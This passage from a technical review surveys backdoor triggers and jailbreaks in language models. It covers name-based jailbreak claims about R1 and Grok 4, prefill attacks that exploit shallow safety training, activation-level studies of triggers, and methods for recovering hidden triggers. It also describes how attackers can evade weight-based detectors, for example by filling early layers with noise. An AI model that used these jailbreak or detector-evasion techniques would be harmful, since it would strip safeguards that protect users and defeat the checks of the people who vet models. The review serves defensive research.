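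A tester could easily check whether an accidental cue also weakens refusal by sending harmful requests to the same fine-tuned models, with and without the code template, and repeating the test on models trained on secure code. I can't reliably guess the result, because training that makes a model volunteer bad advice doesn't necessarily make it comply with harmful requests.

### Published jailbreaks in the training data

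Jailbreak authors post their prompts on websites that developers may scrape for training data. If a model is trained on enough pages that pair a jailbreak with its author's name or catchphrase, the name or catchphrase alone might later jailbreak the model.

There are many jailbreak prompts online. Shen and colleagues collected them from 803 user accounts, 28 of which refined their prompts for more than 100 days. Pages with such prompts make up a small share of the web, but that is no reason to dismiss the idea that triggers could arise without being planted, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish.

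However, what the model learns would depend on what follows the prompt. A page that prints only the prompt lacks the compliant answer that would teach a backdoor. Developers also use published jailbreaks to teach refusal. The safety data in the experiment by Chang and colleagues included jailbreaks from the wild, and they dropped some of their test prompts because those prompts were also in that data. A famous catchphrase might therefore make a model more likely to refuse.

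The most detailed first-hand claim concerns DeepSeek's model R1. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its restrictions after a request that named Pliny, the jailbreak author from the Qwen case, and told the model to free itself as he had freed other models. They say this worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that R1's training data included his public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

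They inferred this from R1's behaviour, and give no success rates or comparison with another model. The request also spelled out what the model should do, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. R1's training data could have included text about Pliny without including his prompts. A simple check would have been to repeat the request with an invented name.

A stronger version of the claim concerns Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. The blog post *Unmasking AI Poisoning Attacks in 2025* (2025) asserts that Pliny's name alone removed all of the model's safeguards, and attributes this to jailbreak prompts on the social network X that entered the model's training data. The post cites no test or source for this.

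The closest first-hand record is a post by Pliny about Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel. In the post, quoted in *Grok 4 Various Things*, he recommends opening a conversation with a short catchphrase, not his name. Another user asked about the 77 websites the model had looked at before responding. *Grok 4 Various Things* suggests that the model had searched for the phrase and found Pliny's site, which would make this a case of text retrieved at run time. This is more plausible because xAI has said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral meme about itself (Willison, 2025).

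Grok 4 may also have rarely refused harmful requests in the first place. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a tester describes getting instructions for chemical weapons on 10 and 11 July just by claiming an educational purpose. This is one person's account without success rates, and a commenter notes that xAI says the model robustly refuses harmful queries. If the tester's experience was typical, $p_{00}$ was already high, and a harmful answer after the catchphrase proves very little about the catchphrase's effect. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025) documented a jailbreak that escalated gradually over a conversation.

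The claim that published jailbreaks have turned a name or catchphrase into a trigger is therefore untested. A proper test would compare models trained with and without the published text, with search switched off. It would measure all four rates, taking $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ from the models trained on that text. It should also include a control name that is equally well known but has no link to jailbreaks.

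One model of each kind would not be enough, because Chang and colleagues found that jailbreaks vary a lot between pretraining runs. Reusing the same seed hardly helps, since when they repeated one run with its original seed, the new models agreed with the original barely more than models from different seeds did. Starting every version from one partly trained model would take less compute, but Chang and colleagues cite work in which branches that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical safety training. The test would therefore need several branches trained on the jailbreak pages and several trained on unrelated pages of the same length. The name would count as a trigger only if it consistently raised compliance in the branches trained on the jailbreak pages and not in the others.

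## How a few tokens change the whole response

A five-token trigger can change a reply of several hundred tokens, whether it refers to an earlier role-play or activates a backdoor in the weights. In both cases, it must act through the same computation the model runs on any text.

### From the trigger to the first output token

The model first turns each token of the trigger into an activation. At every layer, components called attention heads then copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token at position $n$, a head computes a query $q_n$, and for every token $j$ up to that point it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All of these are lists of numbers. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

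$$\sum_{j \le n} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q_n \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \le n} e^{q_n \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The exponentials allow one token to dominate the average. If the exponent for one trigger token is 5 higher than for each of 100 other tokens, the trigger token gets about 60% of the weight, although it makes up 1% of the text.

Attention carries the trigger's influence to the last position before the reply, where the model computes the probabilities for the first output token. A moderate change in the scores that determine those probabilities can reverse the outcome. Suppose the reply can open only with a refusal or with agreement, and refusal scores 7 points higher. Softmax then gives agreement a probability of 0.1%. If the trigger shifts the gap by 9 points toward agreement, that probability rises to 88%. Each later token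 depends on the tokens before it, so the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

The opening matters so much because safety training changes little else, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had no safety training. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

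$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, b) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{b(w)}$$

Here $p$ is the chat model's distribution, $b$ is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer has started, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

The base models also looked safe when researchers wrote the first few words of a refusal for them. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model refuse by raising the probability of a few opening words, because the base model already tends to continue them with a refusal.

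Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write sample answers don't begin a harmful explanation and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom generates a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises it for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues tested the weakness with a prefill jailbreak, which supplies the first tokens of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five supplied tokens and only 57.0% with forty.

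They also tested a planted trigger, which makes the finding directly relevant to reactivation. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 triggered harmful requests with harmful answers, then repeated the training with a constraint on the opening tokens. Each token in a training answer had the weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_0(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}\right)$$

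where $\pi_0(y_t)$ is the token's probability under the original model, $\pi(y_t)$ is its current probability, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After a hundredfold rise in probability, the third token would have a weight of 0.0002 and the tenth a weight of 0.77. Training could still change most of the answer, but hardly its opening.

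The last column below applies the reactivation formula to their rates, with the original model as the baseline.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 1.5% | 1.7% | |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 7.6% | 90.9% | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | Constrained | 1.9% | 10.9% | 0.09 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | None | 1.8% | 1.8% | |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Ordinary | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.80 |
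| Gemma 1.1 7B | Constrained | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.00 |

Protecting five tokens removed most of the backdoor in Llama and nearly all of it in Gemma. The constrained Llama model still learned a database-query task, scoring 98.5 compared with 99.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The original models are an imperfect substitute for clean copies, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion because $R$ is above 0.8.

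### Why the effect is shallow, and whether it has to be

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the shallowness to how language models are trained. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect it get training signal from many loss terms, while a late token contributes mainly to its own term.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so it has little left to learn. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of $1-p$. At $p = 0.99$ the push is only 0.01. Their proof assumes probabilities this close to 1, but they count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary text, and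 at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. The proof therefore describes an ideal case. A weaker form of the explanation may still hold, because much of the remaining push would only teach the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a reply can turn harmful after a long refusal has begun, so protecting a longer opening would not solve the whole problem. They want models trained to recover at any point in a reply.

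Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training cases the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. When an attack supplied the first forty tokens of the answer, its success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same requests, the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request, fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. A GCG suffix, like a trigger, is part of the input and stays in the context throughout the reply, so the GCG result is probably the better guide to how much this training would help against triggers.

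Safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a reply, but newer methods also affect later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It measured how strongly each method suppresses unsafe text between token positions 20 and 100. Averaged over three models, the score was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for training in stages.

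*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method trains the model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it answers. This training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, but hardly changes them afterwards. The paper presents this as removing the single point of attack, but overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so a few tokens still have a large effect. Because those tokens now follow an assessment, a trigger would have to change the assessment's result.

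A model may also still represent a reply as harmful after it has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at these markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones increasingly well as the reply grew longer, and much better than the activations at the last generated token. A monitor could use this signal even after the trigger has changed the opening of the reply.

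### Tracing a trigger by activation patching

None of this shows where in the model the trigger takes effect. Activation patching can test that. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, copy the activation of one component from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes. If $\tilde{x}$ is the second input and $y$ is the output expected from the first, the effect of component $l$ is

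$$\Delta_l = \ln p(y \mid \tilde{x}, \text{with } l \text{ patched}) - \ln p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

If patching one head raises the probability of $y$ from 1% to 10%, then $\Delta_l = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the language-switching backdoors in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. A sequence of three Latin words switches the text from English to French or German. For each trigger, the researchers made ten fake ones with the same number of tokens. They placed real and fake triggers after 1,000 English passages and measured the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

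Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the model's depth, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 24B model, this happened within the first four to seven layers. The attention heads that mattered most for the language switch were mainly in the upper layers, so the model seems to detect the trigger early and change the language late.

The researchers then looked for the heads that ordinarily encode the output language, by comparing English passages with translated ones. They took the ten most important heads for the trigger ($A$) and the ten most important for the language ($B$), and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

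$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give less than 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, used many of the same heads, so the overlap isn't just a by-product of planting the backdoors.

The word "hijack" fits the German results better than the French. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for all three models to predict, with or without the trigger. It made almost no difference for French in the 8B and 24B models, possibly because these models were trained on so much French that other heads could take over. Patching shows that a head can carry the signal, but the model may not need that head.

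A defence that looks for abnormal activations could miss a trigger that works through ordinary language heads. But the backdoor that Lasnier and colleagues studied changed the language of the response, not whether the model refused, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

### Different triggers, similar effects

In a July 2026 study of jailbreak backdoors, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (not the Li groups behind STAR or the memory experiments) varied the trigger and observed the activations. They planted three backdoors in each of two 7B models, then put the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 harmful requests.

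| Model | Backdoor | Trigger at start | In middle | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadNet | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | VPI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | SleeperAgent | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadNet | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VPI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SleeperAgent | 58% | 34% | 48% |

The triggers worked in every position, though not equally well. The paper concludes that position hardly matters. That is fair for two of the Llama backdoors, but a fall from 33 successes to 9 is hard to call negligible.

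They also tested ten alternative wordings of each trigger, which succeeded 30% to 70% of the time on Llama and 6% to 60% on Qwen. These wordings were fragments of the original trigger, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor responds to a trigger's meaning. The comparison also lacks the success rate with no trigger, so some fragments may have had no effect. In the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the model usually refused when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

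In an early layer of Llama-2-7B, activations for harmful requests were similar with and without the trigger. By the middle layers, activations for the triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, and near the final layer they were closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one. Li and colleagues infer that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as harmless. But the model may still represent the request as harmful, and the activations may be similar only because the model is about to comply in both cases.

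Their defence, DeCNIP, searches for strings that produce the same effect and then weakens the neurons that respond to them. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, which process every token separately between the attention steps, it compares the average activation on triggered harmful requests, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with the average on ordinary requests, $A_{\text{norm}}$. It selects a neuron with positive values if

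$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda$$

For Llama-2-7B, $\eta$ was 1 and $\lambda$ was 0.25, so a rise from 2.0 to 3.5 would qualify. In some parts of the layer, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number.

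Pruning cut the average success rate of the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models and four backdoors. Extra safety fine-tuning, the best of seven other defences, left it at 22.6%. Llama-2-7B had the highest rate after pruning, at 10.5%, while the larger Llama-2-70B went from 56.5% to 7.3%. The pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

The reported average after pruning was 2.9% for the strings the search found. The detailed results list 2.08% for Qwen3-8B where the summary lists 0.01%, and using the detailed figures throughout raises the average to about 3.3%. A more serious problem is that the search kept only strings at least 90% as successful as the original trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess that threshold.

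Most of the strings looked like gibberish and had little connection to the original triggers. Yet weakening the neurons that responded to the strings also stopped those triggers from working, so very different inputs seem to lead to compliance through some of the same neurons.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

A conversation can gradually shift a model's activations even without a backdoor. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations in each. They then subtracted the mean over the roles from the model's average activation as an ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high value along this axis means the model is behaving like its default assistant persona.

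The study also tested 1,100 jailbreaks, each combining a harmful question with a role chosen to make the model comply. The three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the models engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the axis seems to control something broader than refusal.

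Lu and colleagues then set a minimum for the value along the axis. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ for the minimum, they replaced each activation $h$ by

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 3, an activation of 1 rises to 3, and an activation of 4 stays at 4. Applying such a minimum to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Roughly a quarter to a third of the role-based jailbreaks would still have succeeded.

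To test whether a role affects how the model answers a later request, the researchers gave it a role and a harmless question, then asked a harmful one after it replied. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

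The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This fits a model that recomputes its state from the context at every turn. If so, a short message could have a large effect even late in a conversation, although the messages themselves also depended on what had come before.

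One conversation with Qwen comes close to showing reactivation. It began with a jailbreak that cast the model as a broker of inside information, and the model answered several unethical questions. Questions about the character's background moved the activations further from the assistant end, while ordinary requests for explanations moved them back. After enough of these requests, the model refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, so the jailbroken state had partly lapsed even though the set-up hadn't changed. Lu and colleagues didn't then mention the character again and repeat the harmful question, which would have tested reactivation directly. They also didn't study reasoning models or any of the leading proprietary systems.

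### One internal variable or several

A reminder in a conversation depends on earlier text that attention can retrieve, whereas a planted trigger depends on the weights. Both have to change the opening of the reply, but the internal mechanisms may differ.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial suffixes, the STAR conversations and planted triggers all act on the refusal direction, which points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes work by suppressing this direction, so text alone can lower the value along it. The STAR conversations also lowered this value. In the pruning study, planted triggers moved harmful requests towards harmless ones, which would probably lower the value too, but Li and colleagues did not measure it.

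Other results suggest that several variables are involved. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a persona direction, computed from a trait of compliance, that is distinct from both the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis. The title implies that persona affects refusal at a later stage, so a change of persona could still change refusal. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) trained a program to control refusal by rotating activations, without giving it the refusal direction. The rotations worked but left the activations far from that direction, and two versions of the method left them in different places. Two triggers could therefore produce the same compliance through different internal changes. The paper does not claim that refusal needs more than one direction. According to the paper, establishing that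 would require forcing the rotation towards the refusal direction and measuring what is lost.

Patching could settle the matter for triggers. A single backdoored model would be enough, because a conversation can jailbreak it without the planted trigger. Let $a$ be the activation just before a harmful reply and $a_{\text{ref}}$ the activation at the same point when the model refuses the same request. With $\hat{r}$ for the refusal direction scaled to length one, the patch is

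$$a' = a + \left[\hat{r} \cdot (a_{\text{ref}} - a)\right]\hat{r}$$

The patch restores the normal value along the refusal direction and leaves everything else unchanged, so it has no effect if the trigger never changed that value. Adding the whole direction instead would be a poor test, because it makes models refuse even harmless requests.

If the patch restored refusals in both states, and the reverse patch made a refusing model comply, both states would depend on the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. If the patch restored refusals only in the state produced by conversation, the backdoor would work through a different mechanism, and a monitor based on the refusal direction would miss it. Researchers could repeat the test with the Assistant Axis in place of $\hat{r}$, and with random directions as a control.

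## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Someone who suspects that a downloaded model contains a backdoor could, in principle, try every possible trigger. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the tester can check 1,000 candidates a second, checking every one-token trigger takes 100 seconds. Checking all $10^{10}$ two-token strings takes about 116 days, and checking all $10^{15}$ three-token strings takes about 32,000 years.

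The real times are longer because one reply isn't enough to tell whether a candidate works. If the tester tries each candidate on 150 harmful requests at 1,000 replies a second, even the one-token scan takes about four hours.

Trigger recovery, or finding an undisclosed trigger, is practical only when some information about the trigger narrows the search. Training on poisoned examples can leave such information in the model's weights, in the text it tends to produce, and in its response to strings that resemble the trigger.

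### Comparing models that share a base

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and the 12 valid entries in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers planted a different jailbreak trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2 7B by poisoning human feedback, as Rando and Tramèr had done. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. Contestants could compare the five models.

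For each model $M_j$, contestants submitted a string $t_j$ of 5 to 15 tokens. The organisers added it to every question $q$ in a private test set $D$ and scored the replies with a clean reward model $r$, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies. The final score was

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} r\big(q,\, M_j(q + t_j)\big)$$

so a lower total was better. The total was 12.0 with no strings added and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

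The two best entries relied on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token. Trigger tokens appear unusually often in poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than most. The winning team, TML, compared each model with the other four. For each comparison it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, then kept only those in all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two tokens can form about 900 million strings of five tokens, compared with about $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary of 32,000. The team started from a random string, replaced one token at a time and kept each replacement that made the model's replies more harmful.

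Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Only four fragments of the second trigger stood out in the embeddings, and Mitka guessed the two missing ones after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable English.

A string scored well if it made the replies harmful, whether or not it resembled the planted trigger. On one model, TML's string scored −7.1 and the planted trigger −5.2, although they had no tokens in common. On another model, even random strings lowered the average reward from 2.8 to −0.5. A team could therefore score well by unlocking the models without finding the backdoors.

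As Rando and colleagues point out, a tester will seldom have several models with the same base and different triggers. The third-placed team, Cod, searched for triggers without comparing models. Its program repeatedly altered and recombined strings to make harmful replies more likely. It lowered the average reward by at least 6.6 points on four models, but by only 1.5 on the fifth.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

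An attacker can keep the embeddings from revealing the trigger by leaving them unchanged during training. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) did this in every experiment and looked for traces of the trigger in the network's early layers instead.

Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted model with the same base. For each token $k$, Khilar runs the base model to find $x_\ell[k]$, the token's typical input to layer $\ell$, and then computes

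$$g_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \left\|\Delta W_\ell^M\, x_\ell[k]\right\|$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is a group of matrices that receive the layer's input. A large value means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot. The suspect model never has to run, which is an advantage if its hidden behaviour might be dangerous.

The raw value is a poor guide, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Between two unrelated clean models, the values for all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range. With $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ for the mean and standard deviation of the token's value across pairs of clean fine-tuned models, the score is

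$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{g_\ell(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

For example, a token with a value of 5.0, a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 1. A token with a value of only 2.0, but a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, would score 10 and be much more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest score across layers 0 to 8 and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

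Khilar's backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city, rather than switching off refusals. The main test covered 14 models with six different triggers, all unusual two-word phrases such as "Quartz ledger". In every model the top token was part of the trigger. If a trigger has two tokens, knowing one cuts the search from 116 days to 200 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, because the tester only has to try every other token before and after it.

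Khilar then tried to defeat the method.

| What the attacker did | Models in which a trigger token came first |
|---|---|
| Took no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Left layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left layers 0–5 unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged, then filled them with harmless changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added a penalty to the training loss for any trace of the trigger | 0 of 8 |

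Filling the deeper block of layers with random noise defeated the method as completely as filling it with changes of the same size copied from a clean fine-tuned model. The noise left all eight backdoors fully working, while the copied changes destroyed the backdoor about half the time. The conclusion of Khilar's paper describes this damage as a drawback of filling the layers, but it occurs only with copied changes, so an attacker would use noise.

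The penalty also had no downside for the attacker. It adds the trigger's values of $\|\Delta W x\|^2$ to the training loss, so the model learns the backdoor while those values stay small. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, though not overall. A method that reported a short list of candidates might therefore find the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many clean models would then look suspicious.

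The tester needs the base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it, which are realistic to get for a popular open model. Model size is a bigger concern, because Khilar tested no models above 0.5 billion parameters. An earlier detector that used only weights had a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

### Making the model reproduce its training data

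A tester who has only the suspect model can exploit memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published on 4 February, announced a scanner based on this idea. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain its four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
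2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before some ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten candidates that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The third step ranks each candidate $x$ by a loss averaged over the prompts $p$:

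$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{p}\left[w_A A(x,p) + w_U U(x,p) + w_N N(x,p)\right]$$

$A$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a trigger, which the backdoored models seem to process almost separately from the rest of the text. $U$ is low when the output becomes more predictable, and $N$ is low when the model's normal reply becomes unlikely. The constants $w_A$, $w_U$ and $w_N$ weight the three parts.

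The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the misses that the researchers explain, the trigger was either absent from the recurring pieces of text or outside the top ten candidates. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

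Part of the trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour. In Gemma 3 270M, one token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. When one token is enough, testing each token in the vocabulary can replace a search for the full five-token trigger. But the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama was more precise, and an attacker could deliberately train for that precision.

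The scanner probably works best when the trigger is a fixed string that recurs in the poisoned examples, because a trigger based on style has no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, so it did not test the whole scanner.

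### Scanning for a known behaviour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on a July 2026 benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Some of the backdoors switched off refusals. Others made the model label harmful requests as safe, write negatively in general, or write negatively about one person.

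The simplest method tested was a vocabulary scan, which added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

These results make the scan look better than it would be in practice. The researchers put the planted trigger on the list themselves and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real tester would have to guess the position, and a list of single tokens would not contain a trigger of several tokens.

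Many other tokens also unlocked the models. One trigger made Llama-3.1-8B answer 97% of harmful requests, but the median success rate for the other tokens was 53%. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so it meant very little that the trigger ranked first.

If ordinary tokens often succeed, some will also score far above average by chance. Suppose each of 24,000 ordinary tokens is tried on 150 requests, with an independent 1% chance of success on each request. The luckiest token would succeed on about 6% of them. If the chance were 53%, the luckiest would succeed on about 70%, and the planted trigger would have to do clearly better than that to stand out.

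Some of the backdoors were also weak. The table shows the strongest backdoor against refusal in each model, measured on a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

In one scan of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th, which is unsurprising because even the strongest trigger adds only 9 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B already answered 45% of harmful requests without a trigger, so its jailbroken state was hardly dormant. Hughes and colleagues regard such generally weak refusals as a warning sign in themselves. They are a good reason to reject a model, but they don't prove that it has a planted backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

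They also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test on which backdoored models' scores shifted by up to about 10 points. However, they measured this shift against clean models with matching training, which they assume the tester does not have.

### Gradients, curvature and the refusal direction

Gradient-guided searches never recovered the planted trigger. GCG, restricted to five-token suffixes, found ordinary jailbreaks instead, as did a variant that also pushed the activations away from refusal. This is expected because the search accepts any string that works, and the planted trigger is only one of many. Also, if recovery required an exact match, a five-token suffix could never match a one-token trigger.

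Hughes and colleagues then looked for a property that separates planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the value of the activations along the refusal direction, for weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change in the input alters the way refusal depends on the weights. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest effect that any input change of a given size can have. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass the weights that normally produce refusal, and so to lower $\sigma_1$. For a candidate $c$ they computed

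$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is the input with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ the input without it. A token with a high success rate and a ratio of 0.2 is probably a planted trigger. One with the same success rate and a ratio near 1 is probably an ordinary jailbreak. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading tokens and nearly none of the planted triggers.

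In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining this curvature score with the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient searches. The comparison favours curvature, because ranking only has to select a trigger already on the list, while a gradient search has to construct the string. The threshold also needs independent testing, because *ToxScreen* sets it at 0.70 in describing the method, but the results use 0.80.

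The refusal direction by itself did not reveal which models had backdoors. Its length at each layer was nearly the same in most clean and backdoored models, and any differences were too small to use. This result doesn't support the post's further claim that a backdoor against refusal seems unrelated to the refusal direction, because the direction's length doesn't show where a triggered request falls along it. The curvature score also depends on this direction.

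### Whether the tester must know the behaviour

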